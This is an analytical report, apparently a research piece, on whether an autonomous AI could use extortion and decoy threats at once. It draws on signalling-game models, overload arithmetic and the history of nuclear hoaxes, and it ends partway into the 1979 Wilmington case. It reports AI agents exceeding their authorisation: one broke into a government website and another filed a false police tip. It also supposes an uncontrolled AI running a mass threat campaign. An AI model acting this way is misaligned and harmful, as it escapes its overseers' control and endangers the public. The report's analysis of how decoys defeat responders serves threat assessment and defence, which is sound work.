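# Extortion threats and decoy threats: whether an autonomous AI could need to be believed and dismissed at once

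## What is an extortion threat, and what is a decoy threat?

An extortion threat is a conditional threat of harm that a sender makes to obtain a concession, such as a payment. A decoy threat is a false threat that makes a real attack harder to notice. Political scientists who study terrorism have learned much about when armed groups make threats and when governments believe them. In 2026, AI agents, which are AI systems that choose and take many steps towards a goal, repeatedly went beyond what their developers had allowed. That raises the question of whether one such system, with nobody directing it, could use threats for extortion and as decoys at the same time.

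Suppose that an AI system outside human control sends threats of mass harm to 200 organisations in a single day, each with a demand. Of these threats, 199 are empty, but the system has prepared the attack threatened in the other one and can carry it out. If it wants concessions, it benefits when recipients believe the threats. If it wants the attack to succeed, it would do better if they ignored the message, so it is puzzling that it mentions the attack at all. The two aims seem to need opposite beliefs about messages that look alike. Whether they do depends on what each kind of threat has to achieve.

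Extortion depends on credibility, the probability the audience assigns to the threat being real. A victim's concession threshold is the lowest credibility at which the victim is better off meeting the demand. The sender's actual ability to do harm matters only if it changes the victim's estimate, so an empty threat that the victim believes brings in as much as a genuine one. Extortionists therefore put effort into proof. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes thieves who took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider and then posted it on a public website to press the company for a ransom, which left the company little reason to doubt that they had the data.

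A disruption hoax is also false, and its sender also wants people to believe it, but it needs no demand because the resulting evacuation or search is itself the harm. In November 2026, an emailed bomb threat led Italian authorities to evacuate hundreds of schools, according to Associated Press' *Italy evacuates hundreds of schools due to bomb alert*. The threat caused this disruption whatever its sender intended.

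In this report, a "warning" is a true notice of an imminent attack, given by the attacker. The Provisional Irish Republican Army (IRA), which fought to end British rule in Northern Ireland, telephoned a warning before its 1996 bombing of central Manchester, which killed nobody. Brown (2015) argues in *The Bomber Who Calls Ahead* that groups warn because they lose political support when civilians die and because the emergency response is expensive for the government.

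A decoy differs from all of these because it benefits its sender only if there is a real attack for it to hide. A disruption hoax, by contrast, has achieved its purpose once the building is empty, even if nothing further happens.

| Kind of threat | What is true | What the audience should believe, for the sender to gain | How the sender gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion threat | Harm may or may not follow a refusal | Harm will probably follow a refusal | The victim makes a concession |
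| Decoy threat | This threat is empty, but a real attack exists | Either that the threats are empty, or that they all need checking | Responders miss the real attack or reach it too late |
| Disruption hoax | There is no attack | An attack is under way | The response does the damage |
| Warning | An attack is under way | An attack is under way | Fewer people die, and the response costs the government money |

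The decoy is the only row in which two contrary beliefs can both serve the sender.

### Brown's four kinds of threat

The best-known classification of threats by armed groups comes from *Force of Words* (2020), an article by Joseph Brown, a political scientist who interviewed former IRA members. It sorts threats by whether the threatened violence is immediate or in the future, and by whether the sender is truthful. A truthful threat of immediate violence is a warning, and a false one is a hoax. A truthful threat of future violence is a pledge, and a false one is a bluff.

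Mahoney (2021), in *Force Of Words*, a review of Brown's book of the same name, describes the second property a little differently, as whether the violence actually follows. This difference matters for extortion. If a sender fully means to attack but the victim pays in time, no attack comes, and sorting threats by outcome would label this one a bluff even though the sender's intention made it a pledge. Intention is the better guide to how extortion works, but it is much harder to observe, since an outsider who sees a ransom paid and no attack cannot tell whether the threat was a bluff or a pledge.

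Extortion threats therefore don't fit into a single category of Brown's scheme. They can be pledges or bluffs, and with a short enough deadline they can be warnings or hoaxes. A threat is extortion because it comes with a demand, and neither of Brown's two properties concerns demands, although the article lists bargaining among the things threats can help with.

Decoys fit even less well. A false threat of an imminent attack is a hoax by Brown's definition, but the hoaxes Brown documents all depend on belief. They force evacuations, add to the disruption from a real bomb elsewhere, or draw police into an ambush, and they all fail if the police don't respond. Brown therefore expects armed groups to keep their hoaxes below the level at which the government would stop responding. A sender who wants a real attack to go unnoticed may instead try to exceed that level.

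The same assumption about belief appears in other work on the subject. *Fake Terrorism*, Nicole Tishler's dissertation on armed groups that hoax, describes hoaxers as people who use lies, harmless materials or empty threats to give the impression of a terrorist act. That description excludes a false threat whose sender hopes to be disbelieved. Tishler's work still comes closest to the idea of a decoy. A 2018 article in *Perspectives on Terrorism*, drawn from the dissertation, lists possible reasons for hoaxing, including to waste counterterrorism resources or to create "noise" that drowns out a destructive attack happening at the same time.

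That is a hypothesis about motive, and it is hard to test with the data. Tishler compared groups that hoax with groups that never do, in one sample of 81 groups from several countries and another of 42 from Canada. The comparison found traits that distinguish hoaxers but could not establish why they hoaxed, because several motives would produce the same record. The decoy is thus a plausible tactic named in this literature, but the evidence for it is much thinner than for the disruption hoax or the warning.

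### Disbelief and overload

Decoy threats can hide a real attack through disbelief or overload. With disbelief, responders come to think the threats are empty, so they ignore the real one too. With overload, responders face more threats than they can check, so they may miss the real one even if they believe every threat.

Suppose responders know that exactly one of the 200 messages is real but cannot tell which. The base rate, the share of threats with a real attack behind them, is then 1 in 200, so the credibility of each message is 0.5%. Responders also have a response threshold, the lowest credibility at which a search or an evacuation is worth its cost. If finding the attack in time would save 1,000 times what a search costs, the threshold is 0.1%. Each message is well above that, so responders want to search all 200 sites. But if they have enough teams for only 20 searches before the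 attack, they have just a 10% chance of searching the right site, so the decoys work even though responders dismiss none of the messages.

Now suppose that finding the attack would save only 100 times the cost of a search. The threshold rises to 1%, and a credibility of 0.5% falls short of it. Responders who reason this way search nowhere, even with 200 teams standing by, so the decoys work because responders disbelieve the threats.

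More staff would help against overload but not disbelief, while better information about which threat is real would help against both. The example also suggests that disbelief is harder to cause when the threatened harm is very large, because a large possible loss lowers the response threshold. A flood of decoys that would lead a police force to ignore threats against empty warehouses might not lead it to ignore threats of mass killing. Tired or sceptical people, however, may not follow these incentives.

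Of these mechanisms, extortion conflicts directly only with disbelief. An extortion threat must be credible enough for the victim to concede, while disbelief requires that threats not be credible enough for responders to act on. Overload sets no upper limit on credibility, because responders who are convinced a threat is real will send a team to the wrong place, as the attacker wants. The same conviction may lead a victim to pay. A threat that seems probably real can therefore serve both extortion and overload, at least until a run of empty searches leads everyone to doubt such threats.

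If the sender never announces the real attack, a decoy that relies on disbelief works only if responders also doubt other signs of the attack, such as an alarm or a witness's report. Overload works without that doubt, because teams that are busy elsewhere are busy whatever the next call is about.

### Victims, responders and the public

So far "the audience" has meant several groups who make different decisions. The victim is whoever can grant the concession. Responders are the police, emergency services and security staff who decide whether to search or evacuate. The public makes neither decision directly, but officials may find it harder to ignore a threat when people are afraid, and harder to keep closing schools and stations when people grow impatient.

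Part of a responder's job is to judge whether a threat is credible. ProtectUK's *Procedures for handling bomb threats*, which is British police guidance, calls this a critical task, particularly when the threatened attack is imminent, and notes that senders use short notice to put extra pressure on decision makers. A victim who has a week to consider a ransom demand may judge the credibility of the same words differently.

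*Force of Words* holds that a single threat can send different messages to different audiences, and Mahoney cites Brown's term for this, "signal splitting". An IRA warning could show restraint to civilians and commitment to the British government. This is at most a partial precedent for a threat that one audience believes and another dismisses, because civilians and government could draw different conclusions about the IRA while agreeing that there was a bomb. To extort victims while responders dismissed the threat, a sender would need the two audiences to disagree about whether there is an attack at all. That would be hard to maintain, since victims usually talk to the police. In some cases the two audiences are hardly separate, as when the demand goes to a government that also employs the responders.

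Authentication could partly separate extortion threats from decoy threats. It is any way of showing that a message comes from a particular sender, such as a code word or a digital signature. A victim who has the code word can tell the extortionist's message from a crank's when others cannot.

### What "autonomous AI" assumes

PBS News' *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (2026) describes AI agents as systems that work on their own to handle tasks for humans. The autonomous AI agent in this scenario also works on its own, but not for humans. It pursues goals over many steps without a person directing it, and its developer has lost control of it.

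An agent could start from an ordinary task and arrive at threats as a means to it. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to be researching public healthcare spending ran into blocks and instead broke into an Australian government website, which nobody had asked it to do. Some engineers think talk of autonomy overstates what agents are. In Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?*, Loris Degioanni, founder of the cybersecurity company Sysdig, says autonomy always begins with something a human hands over, such as tasks, credentials or access. That is probably right about present systems, but it does not rule out an agent turning to threats on its own.

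The scenario assumes much more than that incident shows. The system must be able to keep up a campaign without its developer stopping it, and it must be capable of at least one real attack. It also needs a goal that a concession, an attack or both would advance, but it need not be conscious or hostile.

As of early December 2026, no public report describes an AI running such a campaign of its own accord, whether for extortion or as a decoy. The nearest event on record was much smaller and involved no threat or demand. Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026) describes how one of Anthropic's models, during automated testing, sent a false tip about an unsolved homicide to a Philadelphia police website, which nobody had asked it to do. The model's instructions forbade it to create accounts or submit anything destructive, but did not explicitly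 forbid it to fill in forms. The police system flagged the tip as spam, and no investigator received it.

Extortion by people using AI, on the other hand, is well documented. In the operations that Anthropic describes, including those that ended in threats to leak the data unless the victim paid, AI agents often did much of the work, and in one theft of company login tokens they did nearly all of it. People still chose the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen. These crimes differ from the scenario mostly in who sets the aim, and much less in how much of the work AI can do.

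The lack of a known case is only moderately reassuring, because discovery has been slow. The model sent its false tip on July 18, and Anthropic found the incident in late September. The Australian government has criticised OpenAI for taking almost three months to notify it of the June break-in. Both companies were looking at their own systems. If an agent that had escaped its developer sent an anonymous threat, investigators would first have to work out that it came from an AI.

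## Can the same threats be believed and dismissed?

A threat can be credible enough to act on but not credible enough to justify paying a ransom. If a bomb threat has a 5% chance of being real, the police will probably want to search the building, but the company that owns it may not want to pay. So whether one threat can be both believed and dismissed depends on how much credibility each decision requires. Brown's 2015 dissertation models mathematically how governments decide whether to respond to bomb warnings. The model includes neither ransom demands nor decoys, but a demand is easy to add, and the algebra shows fairly precisely where decoys no longer fit the model.

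### Brown's signalling game

In a signalling game, a sender knows something that a receiver does not, and the receiver has to act on the sender's message. Pawlick and Zhu (2015), in *Deception by Design*, describe two kinds of equilibrium in such a game, where an equilibrium is a state in which neither player gains by changing strategy alone. In a separating equilibrium, senders in different situations send different messages, so the receiver learns the truth. In a pooling equilibrium, they all send the same message, so the receiver has to rely on what it already believed.

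Brown's sender is a militant group and the receiver is a government. The game has four steps:

1. Chance decides whether the group is attacking. The probability that it is, α, is the base rate.
2. The group, which knows whether it is attacking, sends a warning or stays silent. It can do either in both situations, so it can hoax.
3. If the group stays silent, a prankster from outside the group may send a warning anyway, with probability ω. The government cannot tell a prank from the group's own message.
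4. The government sees either a warning or silence, and decides whether to mobilise, for instance by searching and evacuating.

The players' gains and losses depend on these quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G | What it costs the government to mobilise, whether or not there is an attack |
| D1 | Damage from an attack if the government has not mobilised |
| D2 | Damage from an attack if it has; smaller than D1 |
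| Z | Political cost to the government of ignoring a true warning |
| Y | Political cost to the group of causing a mobilisation with a false warning |

The group gains whatever the government loses through G, D1 and D2, so it profits from a search for a bomb that does not exist. Y discourages such false threats, because the group's own supporters may resent the disruption and people may not believe its later statements. Attacking without a warning also has a political cost. For now, suppose that this cost is high enough that attackers always warn.

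In the model, chance determines whether there is an attack. Brown acknowledges that this is unrealistic, but it keeps the model simple by leaving out why the group chose violence or picked a particular day.

### Credibility and the response threshold

Suppose that the group is truthful, so it warns when it is attacking and otherwise stays silent. A warning can then reach the government in two ways. With probability α there is an attack and the warning is true. With probability 1 − α there is no attack, and in that case a prankster sends a false warning with probability ω. The credibility of a warning, θ, is the true share of all the warnings that arrive:

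θ = α / (α + ω(1 − α))

If nobody plays pranks, ω is zero and every warning is true. If ω is 1, a warning arrives at every moment, whether or not there is an attack, and θ equals α. Pranks can therefore make a warning uninformative, but they cannot lower its credibility below the base rate. When α and ω are both small, credibility depends mostly on the ratio between them. For example, if false warnings are nine times as common as true ones, credibility is about 10%.

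The government now compares its expected losses. If it mobilises, it loses G for certain, and D2 as well if the attack is real. If it does nothing, it loses D1 + Z if the attack is real and nothing otherwise. Mobilising is the better choice when

θ > G / (D1 − D2 + Z)

The right-hand side is the response threshold: the cost of responding divided by what a response would save if the threat were real.

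If attackers always warn, a government that has received no warning can be sure that no attack is under way, so it doesn't search. An attacker who struck without warning would then meet no response, so in Brown's model an attacker who wants only surprise has no reason to send a message.

### Adding a demand

Brown's government has no way to buy off an attack. Suppose that the threat comes with a demand for an amount R, and that paying would avert a loss of L if the threat is real. A victim who pays loses R for certain. One who refuses loses L with probability θ. Paying is the better choice when

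θ > R / L

The concession threshold is the demand divided by the loss that paying would avert. Brown does not derive it, but it extends Brown's model by the same reasoning as the response threshold.

L should count only the loss that paying would avert. If the sender might attack even after being paid, or if a search would have stopped the attack anyway, L is smaller and the threshold is higher. The threshold can even exceed 100%, in which case the victim should refuse even if the threat is certainly real. *Deception in Double Extortion Ransomware Attacks* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2023) describes a victim in roughly this position. Criminals had encrypted its files and were threatening to publish stolen copies. As proof, they sent a list of what they had taken. The list was convincing, but it also let the victim judge how little it had to lose. The victim decided that the files were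 unimportant and, since it also had backups, refused to pay. The criminals then published the data.

Payment is also poor evidence that a victim believed a threat. Another victim in the same study did not believe that the criminals had copied any data, but paid because its backups were inadequate and it needed its files decrypted.

### A worked example

Suppose that an attack would do damage of 20,000 if nobody searched for it. A search costs 1 and prevents half of the damage on average. The sender demands 1,000, and paying would prevent the half that a search would miss. For simplicity, Z is zero, so searching and paying each avert a loss of 10,000. The search has to be imperfect, because nobody would consider a ransom if spending 1 reliably stopped the attack.

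The response threshold is 1 / 10,000, or 0.01%, and the concession threshold is 1,000 / 10,000, or 10%. Here is what happens at three combinations of base rate and pranks, still assuming that the group itself is truthful:

| Base rate (α) | Chance of a prank (ω) | Credibility (θ) | Do responders search? | Does the victim pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | About 50% | Yes | Yes |
| 1% | 20% | 4.8% | Yes | No |
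| One in a million | 20% | About 0.0005% | No | No |

The extra pranks in the middle row cut credibility to about a tenth of its value in the top row. The extortion fails because the victim stops paying once ω passes about 9%, but the responders still don't dismiss the threat. They go on searching because 4.8% is still 480 times their threshold.

More pranks would not change that, because credibility cannot fall below the base rate. A base rate of 1% is already 100 times the response threshold, so these responders would search even if a false warning arrived at every quiet moment. In this model, pranks can lead responders to dismiss threats only when the base rate is below the response threshold, as in the bottom row. With attacks that rare, the searches would stop once ω reached about 1%. Extortion would fail at a far lower prank rate, roughly nine in a million.

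This suggests that dismissal is mostly a danger with threats of things that almost never happen. α is also hardest to estimate for these threats. Nobody has good data on how often an attack causing mass harm is under way, and responders whose guesses differed by a factor of 100 could reach opposite decisions about the same message.

Near a threshold, a small change in belief can have a large effect. Pawlick and Zhu analyse a computer network in which the defender has planted honeypots, fake machines meant to attract intruders. In their example, raising the share of honeypots from 40% to 41% makes an intruder withdraw instead of attacking, and the defender's expected payoff jumps.

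In the worked example, the two thresholds differ by a factor of 1,000 because the demand is 1,000 times the cost of a search. As long as the demand is larger than that cost, any threat credible enough to make the victim concede is also credible enough to justify a search, so responders who share the victim's estimate of its credibility would not dismiss it. The victim can believe a threat that these responders dismiss only if the demand is smaller than the cost of a search. With a demand of 0.5, for example, the concession threshold would be 0.005%, and at a credibility of 0.007% the victim would concede but the responders would not search.

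### More threats than responders can check

Brown's government can always mobilise if it is willing to bear the cost, so the model does not allow for overload. Suppose that 400 indistinguishable threats arrive at once, exactly one is real, and 20 teams can each check one site before the attack. The chance of checking the right site is 20 / 400, or 5%, whatever the responders believe, as with the 200 messages in the earlier example.

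Each threat has a credibility of 1 in 400, or 0.25%, which is 25 times the response threshold in the worked example, so the responders would want to check them all. If one of N identical threats is real, each has a credibility of 1/N. Using the same thresholds as before, victims stop paying once N passes 10, the teams run out once N passes 20, and responders stop wanting to search only once N passes 10,000. Overload therefore begins after the extortion has failed, but at one five-hundredth of the number of threats that would cause dismissal.

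A sender could lower the concession threshold by asking for less. But if each of N victims will pay at most L/N, then all of them together will pay at most L, the loss that paying would avert in the one real attack. A larger flood brings in no more money from victims who reason this way, although it puts more strain on responders. This limit depends on the victims knowing about each other. A victim who thinks it has received the only threat may put the chance that it is real far above 1/N, so there seems to be good reason for victims to report threats quickly and for the authorities to tell them about a flood.

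Better sorting can help more than extra staff. If a quick check could rule out nine in ten of the empty threats, about 40 would remain alongside the real one, and 20 teams would have a 49% chance of finding it. Without the check, it would take about 195 teams to have the same chance.

Even partial overload can help an attacker. *Terror Queues* (Kaplan, 2010) models undercover intelligence agents as staff serving a queue of terrorist plots. An agent who has infiltrated one plot is too busy to look for others. In the paper's main numerical example, 100 new plots begin each year, an undisturbed plot takes a year on average to become an attack, and 30 agents stop 60% of the plots. About half the agents are busy at any time.

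Kaplan then extends the model to fake plots, partly because terrorists deliberately spread false information, and notes that time spent on fakes lowers the rate at which agents stop real plots. The steady-state equations of the simpler model give a rough size for this effect. If fake plots permanently occupied 10 of the 30 agents, the share of real plots stopped would fall from 60% to about 46%, and if they occupied 20, to about 26%. Kaplan's agents look for hidden plots rather than answer threats, so these figures only illustrate how the damage grows as staff become unavailable.

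The calculation with 20 teams also assumes that a team recognises the attack when it reaches the right place. Huang and Zhu (2021) drop that assumption in *Combating Informational Denial-of-Service (IDoS) Attacks*. They model an attacker who hides real attacks on a computer system among many feints, both of which set off alerts. A human operator has to inspect an alert to tell whether it comes from a real attack or a feint, can inspect only one at a time, and is more likely to judge it correctly with more time and no interruptions. Feints therefore add to the number of alerts and make each inspection less reliable.

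Huang and Zhu propose using software to highlight only some alerts, such as every third one, so that the operator can finish inspecting each of these properly. The software labels the rest "unknown", and nobody looks at them. In their numerical results, a moderate amount of this deliberate inattention gives the lowest risk, because highlighting everything leads to hasty mistakes and highlighting too little leaves too many alerts unseen.

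The "unknown" label matters for decoys because an operator following this policy dismisses an alert without deciding whether it is real. An attacker who overloads responders can therefore get a kind of dismissal without losing credibility, since responders with too much to do will sensibly leave some threats alone.

### When pranks make militants more truthful

So far we have assumed that the group is truthful. Whether it would want to be depends partly on how many pranks other people are playing, and Brown's model has a surprising implication about this.

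Consider a group that is not attacking and faces a government that responds to warnings. If it sends a hoax, it gains G from the search and pays the political cost Y, for a total of G − Y. If it stays silent, a prankster may cause a search anyway, with probability ω, and the group then gains G without paying anything. Its expected gain from silence is ωG. Silence is therefore the better choice when

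Y > (1 − ω)G

The more pranks there are, the easier this condition is to meet. A group has little reason to risk its reputation on a hoax if strangers are likely to cause the same disruption anyway.

Take G as 1 again, let Y be 0.85, and keep the base rate at 1%. When pranks are rare, the group sends a warning whether or not it is attacking. Its messages pool, so a warning tells the government nothing and its credibility is just the base rate of 1%. Once ω passes 15%, the group stops hoaxing. A warning now comes either from a real attack or from a prankster, and its credibility jumps to about 6.3%. It then declines again as ω rises further, and is back at 1% when ω reaches 1. Up to a point, then, extra noise can leave the government better informed. (The 50% in the top row of the earlier table depends on the group being truthful when ω is only 1%, which requires Y to be above 0.99.)

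Brown compares the result with a similar prediction by Haan and Sloof and notes that their prediction did not hold up in their experiments. Their study, *Noisy signaling* (2011), concerns senders who can show their quality only by spending money on a signal, as a job applicant might by getting a degree. Random noise then distorts the signal. In theory, if receivers start out with a low opinion of senders, a separating equilibrium exists only when there is enough noise. The laboratory subjects did nearly the opposite, separating at low noise and tending to shift towards pooling as the noise increased.

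The theory was still partly right, since high-quality senders who tried to stand out spent more as noise increased, as predicted. At intermediate and high noise, both kinds of equilibrium exist, and *Noisy signaling* (2009), the working paper from the same project, describes noise as influencing which one people ended up in. Theory did better in another experiment, reported in Jeitschko and Normann's *Signaling in Deterministic and Stochastic Settings* (2011), which compared a game with exact signals and one with partly random signals. They found more signalling in the random version, as their theory predicted, and behaviour there matched the theory more closely.

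Neither experiment tests Brown's condition directly. In Brown's game, the noise can only turn silence into a warning, and hoaxers are deterred by a penalty for false warnings rather than by the price of sending a signal. Brown finds support for the prediction in interviews about real armed groups, but that evidence has its own weaknesses. The algebra is right given the payoffs, but relying on a rise in pranks to make anyone more honest seems unwise.

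The mechanism also works only for a sender who profits from any search, whoever causes it. An extortionist gains nothing from a stranger's prank, which makes its own threats less credible. It would do better to authenticate its messages, and Brown treats code words as a way for the group to lower ω for itself. In the worked example, a code that cut ω from 20% to 1% would raise credibility from 4.8% back to about 50%, enough to get the victim to pay. But responders who learned of the code would also know which threat to check, so the same code could make the decoys ineffective.

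### Hoaxes that the attacker sends itself

Brown's model omits demands and limits on capacity, and both are fairly easy to add. The model also gives an attacking group only two options, to warn or to stay silent, which is harder to fix. The group cannot send one true message and 399 false ones, or attack in one place while sending threats about others. The false warnings come from outsiders or from a group that is not attacking, so nobody in the model uses hoaxes to hide their own attack.

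Responders also have less reason to expect honesty from such a sender. Warnings work in Brown's game because the militants and the government both want to limit deaths, even while they fight. The sender of a decoy wants the responders to be wrong. Pawlick and Zhu's honeypot game has the same conflict, since the intruder wants to attack real machines and the defender wants it to attack fake ones. They prove that this game has no separating equilibrium. The intruder does best to ignore how the defender describes each machine and rely on the share of honeypots in the network. Responders who suspect decoys could likewise ignore what the messages claim and rely on how often an attack is under way.

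But if a sender floods responders only when it is attacking, the flood is a sign of an attack. Responders who recognise the pattern can be certain that one of the 400 messages is real, even though each may have a credibility of only 0.25%. To make them doubt the whole flood, the sender would also have to send floods with no attack behind them. If only 1 flood in 100 hid an attack, each message would have a credibility of 0.0025%, and responders with a threshold of 0.01% would ignore them all. An attacker relying on disbelief needs to send many empty floods first, which gives the authorities time to trace it and victims time to learn not to pay. An attacker relying on overload does not need these empty floods, because 20 teams facing its first flood of 400 threats would have only a 5% chance of checking the right one.

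## What must a victim believe before giving in to extortion?

In practice, the victim has to judge three things: whether the sender can do the harm (capability), whether it will do so if the victim refuses (resolve), and whether it will hold back if the victim pays (assurance, a usually unspoken promise). So far this report has simplified these to a single estimate, the credibility of the threat. Extortion works only if the victim is confident enough of all three, and some ways of strengthening one belief weaken another.

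Let c be the probability that the sender can do the harm. If it can, let w be the probability that it attacks after a refusal, and b the probability that it attacks even after being paid. If the harm would cost the victim D and the demand is R, refusing has an expected cost of cwD, while paying has an expected cost of R + cbD. Paying is the better choice when

c(w − b) > R / D

The left-hand side is how much paying lowers the chance of harm. The right-hand side is the concession threshold for a payment that would reliably prevent the harm. Suppose that the demand is 1,000 and the harm 10,000, so that the threshold is 10%:

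| Victim's beliefs | Can attack (c) | Attacks if refused (w) | Attacks if paid (b) | c(w − b) | Does the victim pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly confident of all three | 50% | 60% | 10% | 25% | Yes |
| Doubts capability | 10% | 60% | 10% | 5% | No |
| Doubts resolve | 50% | 20% | 10% | 5% | No |
| Doubts assurance | 50% | 60% | 50% | 5% | No |

A threat's credibility is c × w, which is 30% in both the first and last rows. Responders deciding whether to search need only that figure, so they would take the two threats equally seriously, although the victim would pay only in the first row.

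### Threats and promises

Doubting a sender's resolve is different from doubting its capability. Defense Priorities, an American think tank, illustrates this with two replies to a person holding a gun: "you don't have the guts" and "you can't shoot straight".

Thomas Schelling (1980) explains why resolve is hard to establish in *An Essay on Bargaining*, a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*. With some threats, the sender only announces what it would want to do anyway, as when a firm threatens to cut its price if a competitor does. But a driver who threatens to bump any car that won't give way would have no reason to do it once the threat had failed. Extortion is often like the driver's threat, because attacking after a refusal brings in no ransom and adds to the risk of arrest. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, likewise argues that threats are inherently implausible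 because carrying them out would hurt the sender, who must therefore find a way to make them plausible enough.

Schelling describes several ways to make a threat believable. The sender can stake its reputation on carrying out the threat, hand the decision to an agent who is paid to carry it out, or seem vengeful enough to carry it out even if doing so hurts it too. It can also give up its power to stop, which leaves the victim with the last chance to prevent the harm. For example, if one driver speeds up until stopping is impossible, the other has to yield to avoid a crash, provided the other driver realises that the first can't stop.

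These methods all carry a cost for the sender, either immediately or if it backs down. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) calls these sinking costs and tying hands. A government sinks costs when it pays to mobilise troops, whatever happens next. It ties its hands when it makes a public commitment that voters would punish it for abandoning. Either can be convincing because a bluffing government would be less willing to accept the cost. Slantchev argues that military moves do both at once. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek tested these two mechanisms and two others experimentally and found that each can improve credibility when the costs are high.

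An extortionist can make its threat more believable by spending effort or resources in advance, for example to steal something or build a weapon. Committing itself to carrying out the threat is harder if it is anonymous, since nobody can hold an unknown sender to its word.

Anonymity is an even bigger problem for the assurance. Schelling defines a promise as a commitment to the other party in a bargain, and argues that a bargain needs one whenever someone has an incentive to cheat. Companies benefit from the "right" to be sued because it lets them borrow from people who would not otherwise trust them. A kidnapper may want to release a prisoner who would gladly promise not to inform the police, but neither can find a way to make that promise convincing. An extortionist has the same difficulty, since no court will enforce its side of the deal. Reputation can sometimes replace a court, but only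 if others will see whether the extortionist keeps its promise.

Dividing a deal into small steps can help, because each side then risks little at a time and has a reason to keep its word until the end. This might suit a thief who can return stolen files in batches, but it is less useful to someone who has planted one bomb, because that threat is hard to divide into steps.

*The threat must also leave the assurance believable.* *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion of a book on coercion between states, argues that making a threat more credible and severe tends to make the assurance less credible. In the notation above, a sender that seems eager to attack has a high w, but probably a high b too. Even a sincere sender may punish a victim who complied. It may have tied several demands to one punishment, it may not control others who can attack on their own, or it may learn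 something from the concession that leads it to demand more.

The same work applies this argument to WannaCry, a 2017 attack that locked the files on about 230,000 computers and demanded $300 to $600 for each. Nobody could doubt the attackers' capability, since the files were already locked. But victims had little reason to expect that paying would get their files back, and a week later only about 300 had paid, or just over 0.1%. Doubt about the assurance was probably part of the reason, but some victims may also have had backups or files that were not worth $300.

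A demand can also fail because the victim cannot meet it or cannot prove that they have met it. Schelling's example is the secret ballot. Voters who cannot show how they voted are poor targets for threats, because the threatener cannot know whether they complied.

### The record of nuclear extortion

The longest record of how officials judge such threats comes from nuclear extortion in the United States. Larson (2012), in *Don't Mess with the NEST*, a presentation from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, counts more than 350 threats since 1970 to use a homemade nuclear bomb or a device that spreads radioactive material, and virtually all were hoaxes.

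An early nuclear extortion threat nearly worked. In 1970 an extortionist told officials in Orlando, Florida, that a nuclear bomb was hidden in the city, and demanded $1 million and safe passage out of the country. The Atomic Energy Commission, which was responsible for nuclear materials, first boasted of its security and then admitted that some material was missing. A second, handwritten letter included a drawing of the supposed bomb, which an expert judged roughly accurate, and the city began to assemble the cash. The letter also gave an address for instructions about the money. The house there was vacant, but neighbours told the police about a boy who mowed the lawn. The police arrested the boy, who was 14, after his handwriting matched the letter.

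The drawing was persuasive, although it took almost no effort to make. It was a poor signal in Fearon's sense because a sender without a bomb could produce it as easily as a sender with one.

In 1974 someone threatened to detonate a nuclear bomb in Boston unless the FBI left $200,000 at a particular place. The government's response was chaotic. Scientists and their equipment arrived at different airports (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2023). The threat was a hoax, but it led the government to create the Nuclear Emergency Search Team (NEST), a group of scientists and technicians who search for nuclear devices and help disable them.

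In 1978 Fred Jessen of Livermore set up a programme to assess which threats were credible, because, as Larson explains, mobilising NEST fully for each one would waste time and resources. The Black Vault's *Using Stylistic Analysis to Assess Threat Messages* (1985) describes a project begun the year before, which brought together specialists from two nuclear weapons laboratories, the RAND Corporation and a research company in Syracuse. The specialists' assessments guided both the decision to deploy NEST and what the team did first.

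Reed, in an article based on Larson's presentation, lists the three things the programme judges:

- behavioural resolve, or whether the sender seems willing to go through with the threat
- technical feasibility, or whether the claimed weapon could exist and work
- operational practicality, or whether the sender could realistically carry out the plan

The programme always has two teams assess a threat, so that each can check the other's conclusions. They assess technical feasibility and operational practicality, which both concern the sender's capability, and behavioural resolve, which concerns what the sender would do after a refusal. They don't assess whether the sender would keep its word if paid. That omission makes sense, because the programme advises on whether to send a search team, which doesn't need to trust the sender.

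Published counts of these threats differ widely. The Los Angeles Times' *Secret Unit* reported in 1986 how many the FBI had investigated. Richelson's *The Nuclear Emergency Search Team, 1974-1996* (2009) counted those NEST evaluated. The Federation of American Scientists describes a list in Richelson's book that covers a slightly different period.

| Source | Period | What is counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
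| Los Angeles Times | Up to 1986 | Nuclear terrorist threats investigated by the FBI | More than 70 |
| Federation of American Scientists | 1970–1993 | Nuclear extortion threats | 103 |
| Richelson | 1974–1996 | Nuclear extortion threats and incidents evaluated by NEST | More than 100 |
| Larson | 1970–2012 | Threats to use a nuclear or radiological device | More than 350 |

The longer period explains only about a third of the gap between Larson's figure of 350 and the 103 threats up to 1993. At the earlier rate of about 4 threats a year, the next 19 years would have added about 80. Threats may have become more common, or officials may have started to count more kinds of event. Reed's version of the figure includes threats to attack reactors and threats involving stolen weapons, which Larson's wording leaves out.

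The figures for NEST's own activity also need care. Richelson reports about a dozen deployments by 1996, while the Los Angeles Times reports that NEST had already responded to 20 threats by 1986. Those responses presumably included advice given from a laboratory. A deployment doesn't mean that the threat was real, either. In 1975 NEST deployed to Los Angeles over a bomb threat to the Union Oil company that was also a hoax.

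None of these accounts describes an extortionist who had a nuclear bomb. But even if none of 350 threats involved one, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.9% by the usual statistical rule. That is far above the response threshold of 0.01% in the earlier worked example, so a long record of hoaxes is not enough reason to ignore the next threat, and officials have to examine the details of each one.

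Governments have a reason to refuse even small demands, because a government that pays one extortionist can expect more of them. The cost of those later threats belongs in R. Without it, a demand for $200,000 would have been worth meeting at a credibility of 1 in 50,000, if a nuclear explosion in Boston would have done $10 billion of damage and payment would have prevented it. After the theft described next, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Information Notice No. 79-02, Attempted Extortion* (1979) warned nuclear fuel plants that even failed attempts may attract imitators.

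### Wilmington and Harvey's casino

On January 29, 1979, the manager of a General Electric nuclear fuel plant in Wilmington, North Carolina, received a letter and a vial of an unknown substance. The sender claimed to have stolen uranium from the plant, about 68 kg according to NZPA-Reuter's *F.B.I. thwarts uranium plot*, and demanded $100,000 within three days. If the company didn't pay, the sender would send more vials to anti-nuclear groups and the press. The uranium was low-enriched, the kind used as reactor fuel, and the sender was threatening to embarrass the company rather than to blow anything up.

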